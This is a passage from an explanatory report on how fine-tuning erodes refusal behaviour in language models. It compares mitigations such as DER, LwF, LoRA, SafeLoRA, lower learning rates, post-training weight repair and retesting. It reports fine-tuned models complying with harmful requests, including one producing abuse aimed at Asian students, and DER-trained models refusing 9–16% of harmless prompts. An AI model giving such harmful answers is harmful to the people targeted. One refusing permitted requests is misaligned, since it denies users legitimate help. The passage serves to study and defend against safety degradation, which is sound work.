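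Models trained with DER also refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with about 1% for unprotected training. Models trained with LwF refused only 1% to 3% of them, but their unsafe answer rate jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share of the training data rose to 20%. On each of the three tasks, the paper reports identical unsafe answer rates for LwF with harmless data and with 10% harmful data, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

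### Restricting weight changes

A developer can also limit how far the new training moves the weights, which LoRA does to some extent. LoRA preserved refusals better in the standard Llama 3.1 8B chat model that Guo and colleagues tested than in their copy trained on 256 extra refusal examples. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, only 2.4% of the standard model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. After 5,000 examples, 44.8% were unsafe, compared with 71.2% after full fine-tuning.

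LoRA also protected general ability. After 5,000 examples, the model's MMLU score was 65.3% with LoRA and 28.0% with full fine-tuning, which is barely above guessing. These benchmarks don't measure how well the model learned from Alpaca, so the experiment doesn't show whether LoRA protected the model partly because the model learned less. LoRA also isn't enough by itself, since Fraser and colleagues used it and saw large losses, as did Alssum and colleagues in their unprotected runs.

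A lower learning rate also helps preserve refusals, but it can reduce accuracy on the new task. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made their models more accurate on most new tasks but substantially less safe. A developer who chooses the rate with the best task score may therefore choose the one that damages refusals most.

More targeted methods limit how much training changes the parts of the model involved in refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that such a method preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA during GSM8K training, with competitive mathematics scores. SafeLoRA, an earlier method that adjusts the LoRA matrices to stay closer to safety-related directions, was less dependable. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, models trained with SafeLoRA kept their task scores but gave unsafe answers 24.4% to 72.4% of the time.

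Developers can also restore refusals by adjusting the weights after training. For the clinical assistant, one such repair took 2.9 seconds and raised refusals of HarmBench requests from 57.5% to 72.0%, still well below the original 87.0%. The medical score stayed at about 50%. The strength of the adjustment matters. In a separate run, a full-strength version left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and reduced its medical score to 20.7%.

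### Retesting after each update

Retesting lets a developer reject or repair a bad version before release, but it doesn't itself change the refusals or performance on the new task. The developer has to test the exact version that will be released, because Fraser and colleagues found that another training run with the same data and settings can produce a model that behaves quite differently.

If a model trained to refuse mathematics declines 95% of 1,000 test questions before an update, a fall to 94% afterwards could easily be chance, but a fall to 90% is too large for chance to explain easily. The test should use the same settings as real users and include several responses to each question, because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another. In one of Fraser and colleagues' examples, a model criticized a user for requesting abuse aimed at Asian students, but produced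 the abuse on another attempt.

Counting refusals can also miss changes in the answers the model does give. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Mistral's answers to requests for hate speech became more toxic on average, while Llama's changed much less even though it fulfilled more requests. Developers should therefore also read some of the answers, and check whether the model refuses harmless questions.

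### Public weights and fine-tuning services

Anyone who downloads a model's weights controls its later training. The original developer can publish refusal pairs and tests, but can't make anyone use them. A well-meaning user needs little data to restore lost refusals. Guo and colleagues did it with 10 to 50 safety examples. General benchmark scores mostly held up after that repair, though one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

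With a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights and trains the model on data the customer uploads. The provider can add refusal pairs, use a method such as DER and test the result before the customer gets access. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI in 2025, the log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies. The fine-tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original, although this varied considerably between models. Some of their answers were abusive in a way the original's weren't.

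OpenAI doesn't disclose what it does during this process, so we can't tell from the result which measure worked. In contrast, earlier research that Fraser and colleagues cite found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after training on the same two datasets. A provider's checks cover its own policies and might not detect that a customer's assistant had stopped refusing mathematics, so the customer would have to supply the refusal pairs and run the tests.

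Nearly all of this evidence concerns safety refusals. The main exception is from Song and colleagues, whose models refused unanswerable questions. A mathematics refusal may be easier to lose by accident than a safety refusal, because Nikolić and colleagues needed so little training to install one. Ordinary training data are also much more likely to contain worked mathematics problems than answers to dangerous requests.
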